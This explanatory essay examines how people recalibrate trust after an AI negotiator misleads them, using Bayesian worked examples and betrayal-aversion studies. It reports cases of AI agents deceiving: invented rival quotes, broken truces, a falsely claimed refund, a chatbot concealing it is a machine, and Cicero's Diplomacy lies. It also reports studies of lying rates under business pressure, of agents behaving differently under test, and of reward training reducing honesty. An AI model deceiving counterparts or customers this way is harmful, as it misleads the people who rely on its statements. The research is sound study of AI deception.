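# How people recalibrate trust after discovering that an AI negotiator misled them

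## What does it mean to be misled by an AI negotiator?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that makes offers, statements or promises in order to reach an agreement. Newer ones run on large language models, so they bargain in ordinary prose and can write anything a human negotiator could, true or not. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites two that deal with consumers, Nibble, a haggling bot at the clothing retailer ASOS, and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods. Fortune (2024) described a London engineer who used Nibble to bring a mattress down from £940 to £870, after the bot had refused £500. Agents can also bargain with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026),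 agents built on the AI company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week with no human sign-off, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Some AI negotiators mislead the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 was running a simulated vending-machine business for the testing company Andon Labs. When a snack wholesaler lowered its prices, the model replied that it was "still getting quotes from other distributors that are significantly lower", around $0.50 to $0.80 for chips and $0.70 to $1.00 for cans. Andon Labs says the model made those quotes up, Inc. reported. The wholesaler was another AI model, so no person lost money or trust. But suppose a human wholesaler had cut the price and learned a month later that no rival had quoted anything. How much that person would trust the agent afterwards, and how much they should, depends first on how the agent misled them.

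### Four kinds of misleading conduct

The invented quote is a false statement of fact. Claude Fable 5, a later Claude model, did much the same in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), telling a simulated supplier about "a competing distributor quoting lower" when there was none. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models made up the alternatives they would fall back on if the talks failed. False statements can also concern the speaker's own costs or preferences, which are harder to check than a rival's quote, since a wholesaler can call the rival distributor. In one bargain in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 made a false claim about that cost and then turned down a final offer of 26. The sale would have left the seller 3.6 better off and the buyer 0.6, but without a deal both gained nothing. Many human bargainers consider a bluff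 about one's own limit fair but an invented rival bid a lie, so the two may damage trust to different degrees when discovered.

An insincere promise is one that the promisor does not intend to keep. Andon Labs counted 11 truces that Claude Opus 5 broke with its simulated competitors, against two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. But a broken promise may have been sincere, since circumstances change, and the other party usually sees only that it was broken. False statements about what has already happened can be easier to check. Claude Opus 4.6 told a simulated customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and a real customer could discover this by checking a bank account. If it had instead said "I will refund you" and the money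 never came, the customer could not tell whether the promise was sincere when it was made.

An AI negotiator can also mislead with statements that are true, or at least not false. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller agent that would have accepted $1.29 offered its goods at $1.95 as a "fair price". The buyer could not see that this was about 51 per cent above the seller's minimum, but nobody can disprove "fair" because it is an opinion. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that selective disclosure can also change what someone decides, even when every disclosed fact is true. Negotiation scholars call this paltering. It is awkward for a person who discovers it to complain, because nothing the negotiator said was false.

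The last kind is a hidden machine identity, which Zack Giacomelli encountered when he wanted to sell a 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, the dealership it came from. He exchanged texts with "Quinn", who seemed to be on the staff. Quinn offered $27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car loan, and booked an appointment to close the deal. An employee then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot and that the offer was a mistake and not valid. The chatbot had never identified itself as AI. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), which relays the story from CBC News, reports that the dealership honoured the offer after CBC got in touch.

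All four kinds count as deception only if the agent causes the false belief on purpose, and purpose is hard to apply to software. A workable test is whether the statement contradicts information the agent had and whether the false belief serves the agent's goal. The invented quotes clearly meet both conditions, but other cases are harder to classify. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, an agent in Project Deal apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human who chats online, and the excuse did not obviously help the agent. Researchers can sometimes tell whether a false statement was deliberate by reading the model's recorded reasoning, but the other party to the bargain cannot see that reasoning and has to guess.

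### The other side's agent and one's own

The wholesaler and Giacomelli each dealt with an agent that worked for someone else. A person's own AI negotiator, or delegate, can also let them down. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found buyer agents committing users to purchases they could not afford, and seller agents accepting less than the wholesale cost.

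A delegate that overspends does not necessarily mislead the person it represents, but it would if it reported that $900 was the lowest price on offer when it had a message from the seller offering a lower one. People have a right to expect more from their own delegate than from the other side's agent. Nobody expects a car dealer's agent to look after the customer, so customers already have some suspicion. A delegate is supposed to be on the person's side, and it is very often their only source of information about how the bargaining went.

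Project Deal suggests that people represented by an AI negotiator can get worse deals without noticing. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of a market and, in two of them, gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint means fair to both sides. They were 69 volunteers from a single company, and no AI negotiator had lied to them about a price, but they did not notice the disadvantage even with the records of their deals in front of them. People who never discover a problem have no reason to recalibrate their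 trust, so studies of what people do after discovery cover only the problems that are discovered.

A delegate may also lie to a third party to benefit the person it represents. That person has not been misled and may even have profited. Mirsky and colleagues treat attitudes toward such lies as a separate normative question. That seems right, although anyone who learns that their delegate invents quotes when dealing with suppliers has some reason to wonder whether it reports honestly to them.

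### Trust, and two ways to lose it

Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee. Trustworthiness depends on how the trustee actually behaves. Trust is calibrated when it matches the trustee's reliability and honesty, so a person can trust too little as well as too much. A trust violation is conduct that disappoints the trustor's expectation, whether or not it involves a lie. Trust repair means words or acts that aim to rebuild trust after a violation, such as an apology or the dealership's decision to pay the price after all.

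A violation can raise doubts about competence or honesty. Mirsky and colleagues trace the distinction to older models of trust between software agents, which separated beliefs about a partner's ability from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. The Toronto case raises both doubts. According to the sales manager, the chatbot mistook the loan balance for the amount the dealership should pay, when the car was worth closer to $20,000 to the business. The chatbot also did not disclose that it was a machine, which would have shown a lack of candour even if the price had been right. BMW Toronto needed a separate change to address each problem. Only human employees will now present buy-back offers, and the dealership will tell customers when they are talking to an AI.

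There is some dispute over whether honesty matters when the trustee is a machine. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, summarise a literature which holds that AI systems lack intentions, so people deciding whether to trust them care about ability and reliability rather than goodwill. They think the related assumption that an AI cannot reciprocate in any socially meaningful way is becoming outdated. The older view looks especially hard to maintain for negotiators, because an agent that invents a rival bid and gets the discount has not malfunctioned from its owner's point of view. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get better deals made it a stronger bargainer but a less honest one. If competence can rise while honesty falls, a single rating of "trust in the AI" will obscure whether the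 agent is honest, which is what a counterpart most needs to know.

### Three games

Much of the evidence on how trust changes after a violation comes from simple games that people play for money. These games reduce a negotiation to one or two choices, which makes their results easy to compare but also makes the games less like real negotiations, such as haggling over a used car.

The trust game comes closest to the definition above. In the version that Yan and colleagues describe, both players start with $10. The trustor sends any part of it to the trustee, the experimenter triples what was sent, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. If the trustor sends $5, the trustee receives $15. A trustee who keeps it all finishes with $25 and leaves the trustor with $5. In a pooled analysis of many such experiments between people, trustees returned on average about 37 per cent of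 what they received. At that rate, the trustee in this example would return $5.58, leaving the trustor with $10.58 and the trustee with $19.42. The trustor breaks even when the trustee returns one third, so trusting an average stranger earns a small profit.

The amount sent measures trust and the share returned measures trustworthiness. The amount sent is an imperfect measure, because people who are generous or enjoy a gamble also send more. The players can't communicate in the basic game, so a trustee who returns nothing violates trust without lying. To study deception, experimenters have to add messages, such as a promise from the trustee to return half, made before the trustor decides.

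In the prisoner's dilemma, both players take a risk because each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that two cooperators earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector earns $5 and the betrayed cooperator nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, however, steady cooperation earns each player $30, while a player who always defects earns $14 against a partner who cooperates once and then defects in return ($5 in the first round and $1 in each of the other nine). The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated game famous with computer tournaments in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which "nice" strategies did well. The repeated game is useful for studying trust because it continues after the violation, so researchers can watch cooperation collapse and see whether, and how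 fast, it returns. They cannot observe motives directly, since a player who defects after a betrayal may fear another one or may want to get even.

The ultimatum game is about fairness and punishment more than trust. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the responder, can accept the split or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. If the proposer offers $2 and keeps $8, a responder who cared only about money would accept. A responder who refuses gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8, so the lowest offer a responder will accept shows how much they are willing to give up to punish a bad one.

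Real bargaining usually leaves room for a counteroffer. Fu and colleagues therefore had participants divide 100 points over up to three stages, with the proposer and responder switching roles each time and the last stage working as an ultimatum. An even split was worth 50 points to each player at the first stage, but only 30 to one and 20 to the other at the second, because their points lost value at different rates. This is closer to a real negotiation, though it still involved no claims about rival bids.

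### Choices and survey answers

Games measure what people do when money is at stake, but most research on trust in AI uses questionnaires and rating scales. Yan and colleagues caution that the two can diverge, since people may report that they distrust an AI and still rely on it. This can be rational. For example, a shopper who thinks a bot is a liar may still buy from it if its price is lower than the shop next door's. The reverse can also happen, when someone politely rates an agent as trustworthy but double-checks every figure it gives.

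A choice is evidence of trust only if the person making it could lose something by it. Giacomelli accepted the reinstated offer immediately, but this is weak evidence that he trusted the dealership again. By then, the offer was about $7,000 more than the dealership thought the car was worth, and a national broadcaster was watching. To find out whether his trust had recovered, we would need to see how he behaved in a second deal, with no reporter involved, where he could lose money by believing the dealership.

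## How far should one lie lower a person's trust?

A person who stops trusting an AI negotiator after one lie may be overreacting or drawing a sensible conclusion. One way to judge is to calculate how much the lie should lower their trust using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The calculation requires estimates of how often honest and dishonest agents say false things, which researchers have only recently begun to measure in language models.

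### A worked example

Suppose there are just two types of AI negotiator. Honest agents try to tell the truth, but 5 per cent of their statements are false by mistake. Strategic agents say whatever gets them a better deal, and 40 per cent of their statements are false. A wholesaler initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent it is negotiating with is honest. These numbers are made up for illustration.

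The wholesaler then catches the agent in a falsehood. Of 100 such agents, 80 would be honest, and 4 of those would have said something false. The other 20 would be strategic, and 8 of those would have. Only 4 of the 12 agents that said something false are honest, so the estimate should fall from 0.8 to one third:

P(honest | falsehood) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3

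This probability is the expectation that trust is based on, rather than trust itself, and "trust of 0.8" is shorthand for a probability of 0.8. With the fall, the chance that the agent's next statement is false rises from 12 per cent to 28 per cent. The wholesaler might accept that risk when buying one box of crisps, but not when buying a year's supply.

Verified truths restore trust slowly, because strategic agents also tell the truth most of the time. The falsehood divided the odds of honesty by eight (0.40/0.05), from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 2. Each verified truth multiplies the odds by only about 1.58 (0.95/0.60). Five in a row would raise trust to 0.83, slightly above its starting level of 0.80, whereas a second falsehood straight after the first would lower it to 0.06. People whose trust recovers slowly in an experiment are therefore not necessarily holding a grudge.

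Two people can react very differently to the same lie and both be right. Someone whose trust started at 0.95 should end up at 0.70, and someone who started at 0.5 should end up at 0.11. Even a drop from 0.8 to 0.05 makes sense for a person who thinks that honest software says something false only about once in 200 statements. That person may be wrong about the error rate, but the reaction is reasonable given that belief.

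### When the agent expects a check

The recovery in this example assumes that strategic agents lie just as often when they expect a check, but a sensible liar would lie less. If strategic agents always tell the truth when they expect a check, a verified truth counts slightly against the agent, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes under inspection and strategic ones never do. Five verified truths would then lower trust from 0.33 to 0.28.

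Most real cases probably fall in between. If strategic agents foresee half of the checks, 20 per cent of their checked statements are false, and it takes about twelve verified truths for trust to return to 0.8. The original lie still counts fully against the agent, because the agent evidently did not foresee that check. So a person deciding whether to trust the agent again learns most from checks it could not foresee, such as ringing the rival distributor weeks after the sale. A good record on delivery dates is weak evidence about claims that nobody can check, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.

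Software has behaved differently under test in at least one earlier case. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, describe evolving digital agents that came to "play dead" during a safety test that removed variants that replicated too fast. Selection produced that behavior, and the experiment did not involve bargaining, but training a negotiator against a predictable inspection could plausibly have a similar effect.

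### Putting measured rates into the formula

The best source for the two rates is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a test called KnownLieBench. Eighteen models played customer-service agents in 112 cases about matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of them, the company owed the customer something. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed, so they would not mistake ignorance for lying. They then privately gave it a business reason to deny the claim, such as cash refunds counting against its performance record, but did not mention lying. Another language model played the customer, and a third judged the transcripts.

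The models divided into two groups much like the types in the example. Six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lied in fewer than 5 per cent of conversations where the customer was owed something, and several never did. Eleven others averaged about 38 per cent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro above 50. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between, at 9 to 16 per cent. Without the business pressure, the 16 models with reported figures each made false claims in at most 2.1 per cent of conversations. When the researchers told the models outright to deceive the customer, the rate among the eleven rose to about 91 per cent.

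The table shows the formula's results for these rates, again starting from trust of 0.8. In the measured rows, the unit is a whole conversation instead of a single statement.

| Honest agents: rate of falsehood | Strategic agents: rate of falsehood | Trust after one falsehood | Verified truths needed to regain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 0.33 | 5 |
| 2% (measured) | 38% (measured, business pressure only) | 0.17 | 7 |
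| 2% (measured) | 91% (measured, told to lie) | 0.08 | 2 |

With measured rates, one lie should lower trust more than in the illustration, mainly because honest agents seem to make fewer false claims than the example assumed. In the last row, trust falls furthest but also returns fastest, because an agent with orders to deceive lies in almost every conversation. Two honest conversations are therefore strong evidence that an agent has no such orders, but weaker evidence that it doesn't lie occasionally.

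These figures probably overstate how much a lie should lower a real customer's trust. KnownLieBench left out cases where the model got the neutral question wrong, which GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.3 did in about one in ten owed cases. A customer who hears a false denial can't ask the agent a neutral question in private, and so can't tell a mistake from a lie. If honest agents wrongly denied one claim in ten, a single false denial should lower trust from 0.8 to only about 0.5. How much to blame an agent for a falsehood therefore depends a good deal on how often agents of that kind are mistaken.

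### Lies that nobody catches

Customers miss some lies, so a conversation that seems honest is weaker evidence that the AI was honest. In the group of eleven models, simulated customers who began with low trust caught about 72 per cent of the lies told under business pressure, while those who began with high trust caught 32 per cent. When the models had instructions to lie, the two groups caught 95 and 57 per cent. The low-trust customers did better because their instructions made them more willing to look up the company's policy.

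After catching one lie, a customer needs a run of conversations in which nothing seems wrong before trust returns to 0.8. At the measured rates, that takes about ten conversations for a customer who checks as much as the suspicious ones and about 24 for one who checks as little as the trusting ones. A customer who verified everything would need seven. A person who has just caught a lie will probably check more for a while, so each good experience is stronger evidence.

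The models showed little sign of adapting to a customer who checks. As a group, the eleven lied in about 38 per cent of conversations whether the customer's initial trust was high, medium or low. This mildly eases the worry that agents tell the truth only when checked. However, nobody told the agents how suspicious the customer was, so they could only have inferred it from the customer's messages.

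KnownLieBench also reports how much trust the simulated customers lost, but this is not evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the loss. The paper warns against reading these numbers as human trust dynamics. Under the rule, a detected lie lowers a trust score t by 0.10 + 0.45t, which takes a customer from 0.80 to 0.34. This happens to be almost exactly the fall in the worked example. The score then recovers more slowly than Bayes' rule would suggest, reaching only about 0.46 after five clean conversations.

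### Bargaining is harder to score

Bargaining usually lacks the kind of written policy that settles who is right in customer service, and estimates of how often agents deceive vary with the setting and the definition. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bidding for contracts had deception rates above 84 per cent even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive led GPT-5 to fabricate more in its bids, but the models did not win more often. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game announced for their next turn with what they then did. The announcements were false 44 per cent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent when they did. Most of the false announcements were bluffs and diversions, and outright backstabbing accounted for at most 2 per cent of all announcements.

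A mismatch between words and actions can also be harmless. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counts any departure from a public announcement as a lie, but separates selfish and sabotaging lies from altruistic ones and those that leave everyone better off. If a player announces that it will catch five fish and takes three to spare the stock, its word is unreliable, but the other players have little reason to fear that it will exploit them.

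*Used Car Salesbots?* studied haggling, again with models on both sides. Five models bought and sold ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, over up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages. In some versions, only one side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 scored the better-informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A 2 meant that it withheld information without lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in those versions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest overall, and when selling in one bargain, it claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

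Most of this was misleading talk rather than outright lying, but judges disagreed about where the line falls. When GPT-5.2 rated the two Claude models and itself in the one-sided versions, it gave the score for an outright lie 4 to 7 per cent of the time. A second judge, GLM 5.2, did so 10 to 25 per cent of the time. One of the researchers scored 20 of the bargains and was stricter than either model. People who discover the same sales talk may disagree just as much about whether it was a lie.

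If nearly all negotiators misstate their limits, catching one doing it should barely change anyone's trust in that negotiator, because otherwise honest agents do it as well as strategic ones. A buyer who is shocked to learn that "this is my lowest price" was untrue has learned something about bargaining in general, and should have discounted the claim in the first place. Catching a negotiator inventing a rival quote should lower trust more, provided that honest agents do not invent them.

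### One lie from many copies

A car salesman's lie reveals a good deal about him and only a little about his colleagues. But copies of one AI model with the same instructions share their dispositions, so when one customer catches a lie or verifies a truth, that is evidence about the agent every other customer is dealing with. In the worked example, if ten customers each check one statement, the chance that all ten are true is 0.6 per cent for a strategic model and 60 per cent for an honest one. Customers who pool their experience could therefore learn in a day what would take any one of them months.

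Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. If an agent misreads a returns policy and gives ten customers the same wrong answer, those answers amount to one piece of evidence, and treating them as ten separate falsehoods would make an honest agent seem dishonest.

An agent's tendency to lie seems fairly stable when nothing about the agent changes, even though language models word their answers differently each time. KnownLieBench repeated its tests for three models in eight areas of customer service. When the models had instructions to lie, 22 of the 24 lying rates came out exactly the same. Under business pressure alone, the rates differed by 9 percentage points on average, which is less than one of the eight cases behind each rate. But the same model could behave quite differently in different areas, so a lie about a refund is weaker evidence about how it would handle an insurance claim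 than about how it would handle another refund.

How often a chatbot lies can depend heavily on its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims in about 0.5 per cent of conversations without business pressure, 12.5 per cent with it, and 87 per cent when told to lie. A lie is therefore partly evidence about whoever wrote the instructions, even though a customer would see the same chatbot, perhaps with the same name and manner, in all three situations. Experiments on distrust of the represented person examine whether people actually spread the blame this way.

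Old evidence can also become less relevant when a company releases a new version of its agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36 to 39 per cent of conversations under business pressure, roughly three times the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a customer who relied on the older model's long good record would have trusted the newer one too much. A new version can also justify more trust. If trust has fallen to one third and there is an even chance that the company has since replaced the agent with one that deserves the original 0.8, trust should rise to 0.57. But the company has a motive to announce a fix whether or not it has made one, and the customer usually cannot inspect the new version.

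Training for profit could make a new version less honest, as it did with the Qwen3-8B bargainer in *Used Car Salesbots?*. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They based the reward only on the model's share of the gains from each deal, with no reference to deception. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the method, from a starting level of about 2. Training it as a buyer lowered the score by about 0.35. In the more extreme seller case, the average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer, who would have done better to walk away.

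KnownLieBench found no such effect when its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour the company. Under business pressure, the model lied in 51 per cent of conversations before the training and in 50 to 53 per cent afterwards. Training it to favour the customer reduced lying to 40 per cent in one version. This finding may not conflict with the earlier one, since a yes-or-no count of lies can miss a shift towards misleading talk that a graded score picks up, and Llama was already lying in half of its conversations. Still, it is too early to say that training for profit always makes an agent less honest.

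### Earlier negotiators and the dispute over Cicero

Machines were bargaining deceptively before today's chatbots existed. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide a few items by chatting. Some of the agents learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. As *Used Car Salesbots?* points out, negotiation research of that generation did not audit its agents' honesty, so it provides no lying rate for the formula.

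Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then move simultaneously. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games in 2022. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

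Meta tried to make Cicero honest by design. A planning module chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and a language model wrote a message to fit them. To teach the system to link messages with moves, the researchers used games in which players seemed to be telling the truth. But Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. It could send a promise of support that matched its plan, change the plan a minute later and send no correction. Some messages also didn't match the plan when they were written. Experts judged 93 per cent of a sample consistent with it, before filters removed some of the bad ones.

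Park and colleagues reviewed the game records and called Cicero "an expert liar". Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers argue that Cicero cannot have simply changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany first. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

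*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Lewis as saying that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab" but "sometimes it changes its mind". The essay also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that honesty is a property of the whole system, so parts that are each honest can still produce deceptive behaviour together. According to The Washington Times (2024), Meta responded to the criticism by stressing that it had trained its models only to play Diplomacy.

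Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Meta's claim is about whether each message matched the plan behind it, while Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some other goal. Meta could defend the North Sea message by arguing that the AI replans constantly, so its plan might have switched to defending England and back again. This defence is weak, and it does not cover the message about the girlfriend, which had nothing to do with any plan.

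Whether an agent lied or sincerely changed its plans matters less than it seems to the player who relied on its promise. If honest agents often change their plans, a broken promise is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false statement of fact. Suppose honest agents break 20 per cent of their promises and strategic agents break 40 per cent. One broken promise should then lower trust in the agent's honesty only from 0.8 to 0.67. But England loses the territory either way, and an ally that sincerely changes its mind every few minutes is unreliable.

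*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing here to evidence about people. In 24 games, human players who knew that an AI was taking part marked each message they received as true or a lie. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the 7.1 per cent for messages from other humans. Yet an automatic check for broken commitments flagged only 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans, against 1.5 per cent of messages between humans. About half of the messages it flagged were false alarms, and it missed lies about anything other than moves, so it cannot show that Cicero was more honest than the humans. Still, the results suggest that the players' suspicions were a poor guide to who broke their word.

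The messages between humans allow a better test, because senders recorded their own deliberate lies. They admitted to 45, of which recipients spotted five. Recipients also marked 157 other messages as lies that the senders had not labelled that way. About 3 per cent of suspicions were therefore right, only slightly more than the roughly 2 per cent of all messages that were lies. It makes sense to divide the odds of honesty by eight, or by nineteen at the measured rates, when someone has confirmed a falsehood, such as a rival quote that the rival denies giving, but a hunch that the other side is lying should hardly change those odds.

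## Why does betrayal cost more than an equal loss, and is it so with a machine?

Suppose two wholesalers catch the same AI negotiator in the same lie, and both conclude that its next statement has a 28 per cent chance of being false. One might keep trading because that risk is acceptable at the right price, while the other might refuse because losing money to a liar feels worse than losing the same amount to a bad harvest. Economists call the second attitude betrayal aversion, which means being less willing to take a risk when it depends on another party's choice than when the same risk comes from chance.

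Betrayal aversion makes distrust harder to interpret. The second wholesaler may have judged the agent's honesty accurately, in which case better information would not change their mind. Nearly all the evidence comes from people deciding whether to trust a stranger who has not yet done anything to them. A few studies replace the stranger with a machine, but the machine does not haggle or make promises. How people react after a machine has let them down is a separate question.

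### Same prizes, different source of risk

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, compared three games in which a player could take $10 for certain or take a risk that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second player decided the outcome. A fair choice gave both players $15, while a selfish one gave the second player $22 and the first $8. The "risky dictator game" had the same payoffs for both players, but a marble drawn from an urn decided the outcome and the second player had no say. The third game was a lottery with the same $15 or $8 and no second player.

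Each first player named a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would give up the certain $10. In the trust game, this was the smallest share of trustworthy second players they would accept. The second players had already committed to a choice, so the researchers knew the actual share. If it was at least as high as the first player's threshold, that player took the risk. Otherwise, they got $10.

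This procedure rewards honest answers. If a player would accept a 30 per cent chance but says 50, and the actual share turns out to be 40 per cent, the player gets $10 despite preferring the gamble. Exaggerating cannot improve the odds, because the answer has no effect on what the second players do.

Someone who cared only about average winnings would set the threshold at 2/7, or about 0.29, because a 2/7 chance of $15 and a 5/7 chance of $8 average out to $10. The 85 first players, mostly American students, asked for better odds. Their thresholds averaged 0.37 in the solo lottery and 0.32 in the risky dictator game. The difference was not significant, so it mattered little that someone else was also getting money. In the trust game, where a person rather than an urn could leave them with $8, they wanted much better odds, 0.54 on average.

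### Putting a number on it

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) turned the gap between the thresholds into a cost. If the $15 prize has a value of 1 and $8 has a value of 0 when chance is to blame, the certain $10 has some value s in between. A gamble with probability p of success is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so a person should accept it once p reaches s. This makes s the person's threshold when chance decides.

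Now suppose that $8 feels worse when another person has chosen it, so that its value falls from 0 to −b. At the new threshold, MAP (for minimum acceptable probability), the risk must again be worth exactly as much as the certain $10:

MAP × 1 + (1 − MAP) × (−b) = s

MAP = (s + b) / (1 + b)

If b is zero, the two thresholds are the same. Pooling all their data, Bohnet and colleagues estimated a threshold of 0.402 when chance decided and 0.147 more, or 0.549, when a person did. Rearranging the formula gives the cost of betrayal:

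b = (MAP − s) / (1 − MAP) = 0.147 / 0.451 ≈ 0.33

Betrayal therefore lowered the value of the bad prize to players by about a third of the difference in value between the good prize and the bad one. If value rose evenly with money, that would be about $2.30, so a player who got $8 because someone cheated them would feel the same as one who got $5.70 through bad luck. This conversion is rough because the formula describes one person and the inputs are averages.

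The estimate is also a net figure. People may enjoy having their trust honoured more than they enjoy winning a lottery, which would lower the threshold. If that pleasure were worth 0.1 on the same scale, the aversion to betrayal would have to be about 0.45 to produce the same answers.

At even odds, taking the risk pays $11.50 on average, while playing safe pays $10. A person with the average thresholds would accept those odds from an urn but refuse them from a stranger, giving up $1.50 on average to avoid the chance of betrayal. The difference between the two thresholds can also delay a return to trust. In the earlier example, one lie cut the probability that an agent was honest from 0.8 to 0.33. If an honest agent always delivered the $15 and a strategic one never did, one verified truth would raise the probability to 0.44. That would be enough for someone who treats the agent like an urn,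 but someone who treats it like a stranger would need a second verified truth, which would raise the probability to 0.56.

### Six countries

The 2008 study added students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to the original American sample. The average threshold was higher in the trust game in all six countries, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Country | Threshold when a person decides | Threshold when chance decides | Difference | Second players who were trustworthy |
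|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |

The differences in Brazil and China were not statistically significant. The Swiss difference was significant at the 10 per cent level in one test and the 5 per cent level in another. The Brazilian and Chinese results are weak evidence that people there mind betrayal less. Only 21 people in China gave a threshold in each of the two games, and with answers as varied as theirs, a study of that size would miss a true gap of 0.15 about half the time. None of the five new countries differed significantly from the United States in betrayal aversion.

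### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found almost the opposite at Cornell University. Students received $5, which they could keep or hand to a stranger. If they handed it over, it grew to $20, and the stranger either returned $10 or kept all of it. The same students also chose whether to bet $5 on the colour of a ball for a chance to win $10. When the researchers put the chance of success at 46 per cent, 54 per cent of students trusted the stranger but only 29 per cent took the bet, although both risks lost money on average. At an 80 per cent chance, 70 per cent trusted and 78 per cent bet, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of 40.

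Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people hate to signal distrust to a particular person, even an anonymous one they will never meet. In another of their experiments, over 60 per cent of people handed over the money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 per cent when they would get one only after deciding to trust. On this view, asking for a threshold removes the social pressure, because people are setting terms for a crowd of strangers before getting involved with any of them. Both sides may therefore be right: people dislike betrayal and prefer to avoid situations that risk it, but once they face someone, they dislike giving offence even more.

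The payoffs also differed. A Cornell student who kept the $5 left the stranger with nothing, whereas playing safe in the earlier games gave both players $10. Fetchenhauer and Dunning doubt that this explains the result, because Bolton and Ockenfels found that people were no more likely to gamble when playing safe left the other person with nothing. In *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions* (2019), Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues varied the payoffs across two laboratory studies with 839 participants and again found no sign that betrayal aversion guided decisions.

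The dispute matters for AI negotiators because people may not mind offending software. A buyer who would feel rude asking a human dealer for proof of a rival bid can demand it from a chatbot without embarrassment. If people neither fear betrayal by machines nor feel embarrassed to show them distrust, they could end up trusting machines more or less than they trust strangers, depending on which feeling is stronger with strangers. The setting probably matters too. A shopper offered a deal by a chatbot faces a yes-or-no choice, as the Cornell students did, while a firm that decides in advance which agents it will deal with is closer to naming a threshold.

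### Odds that nobody knows

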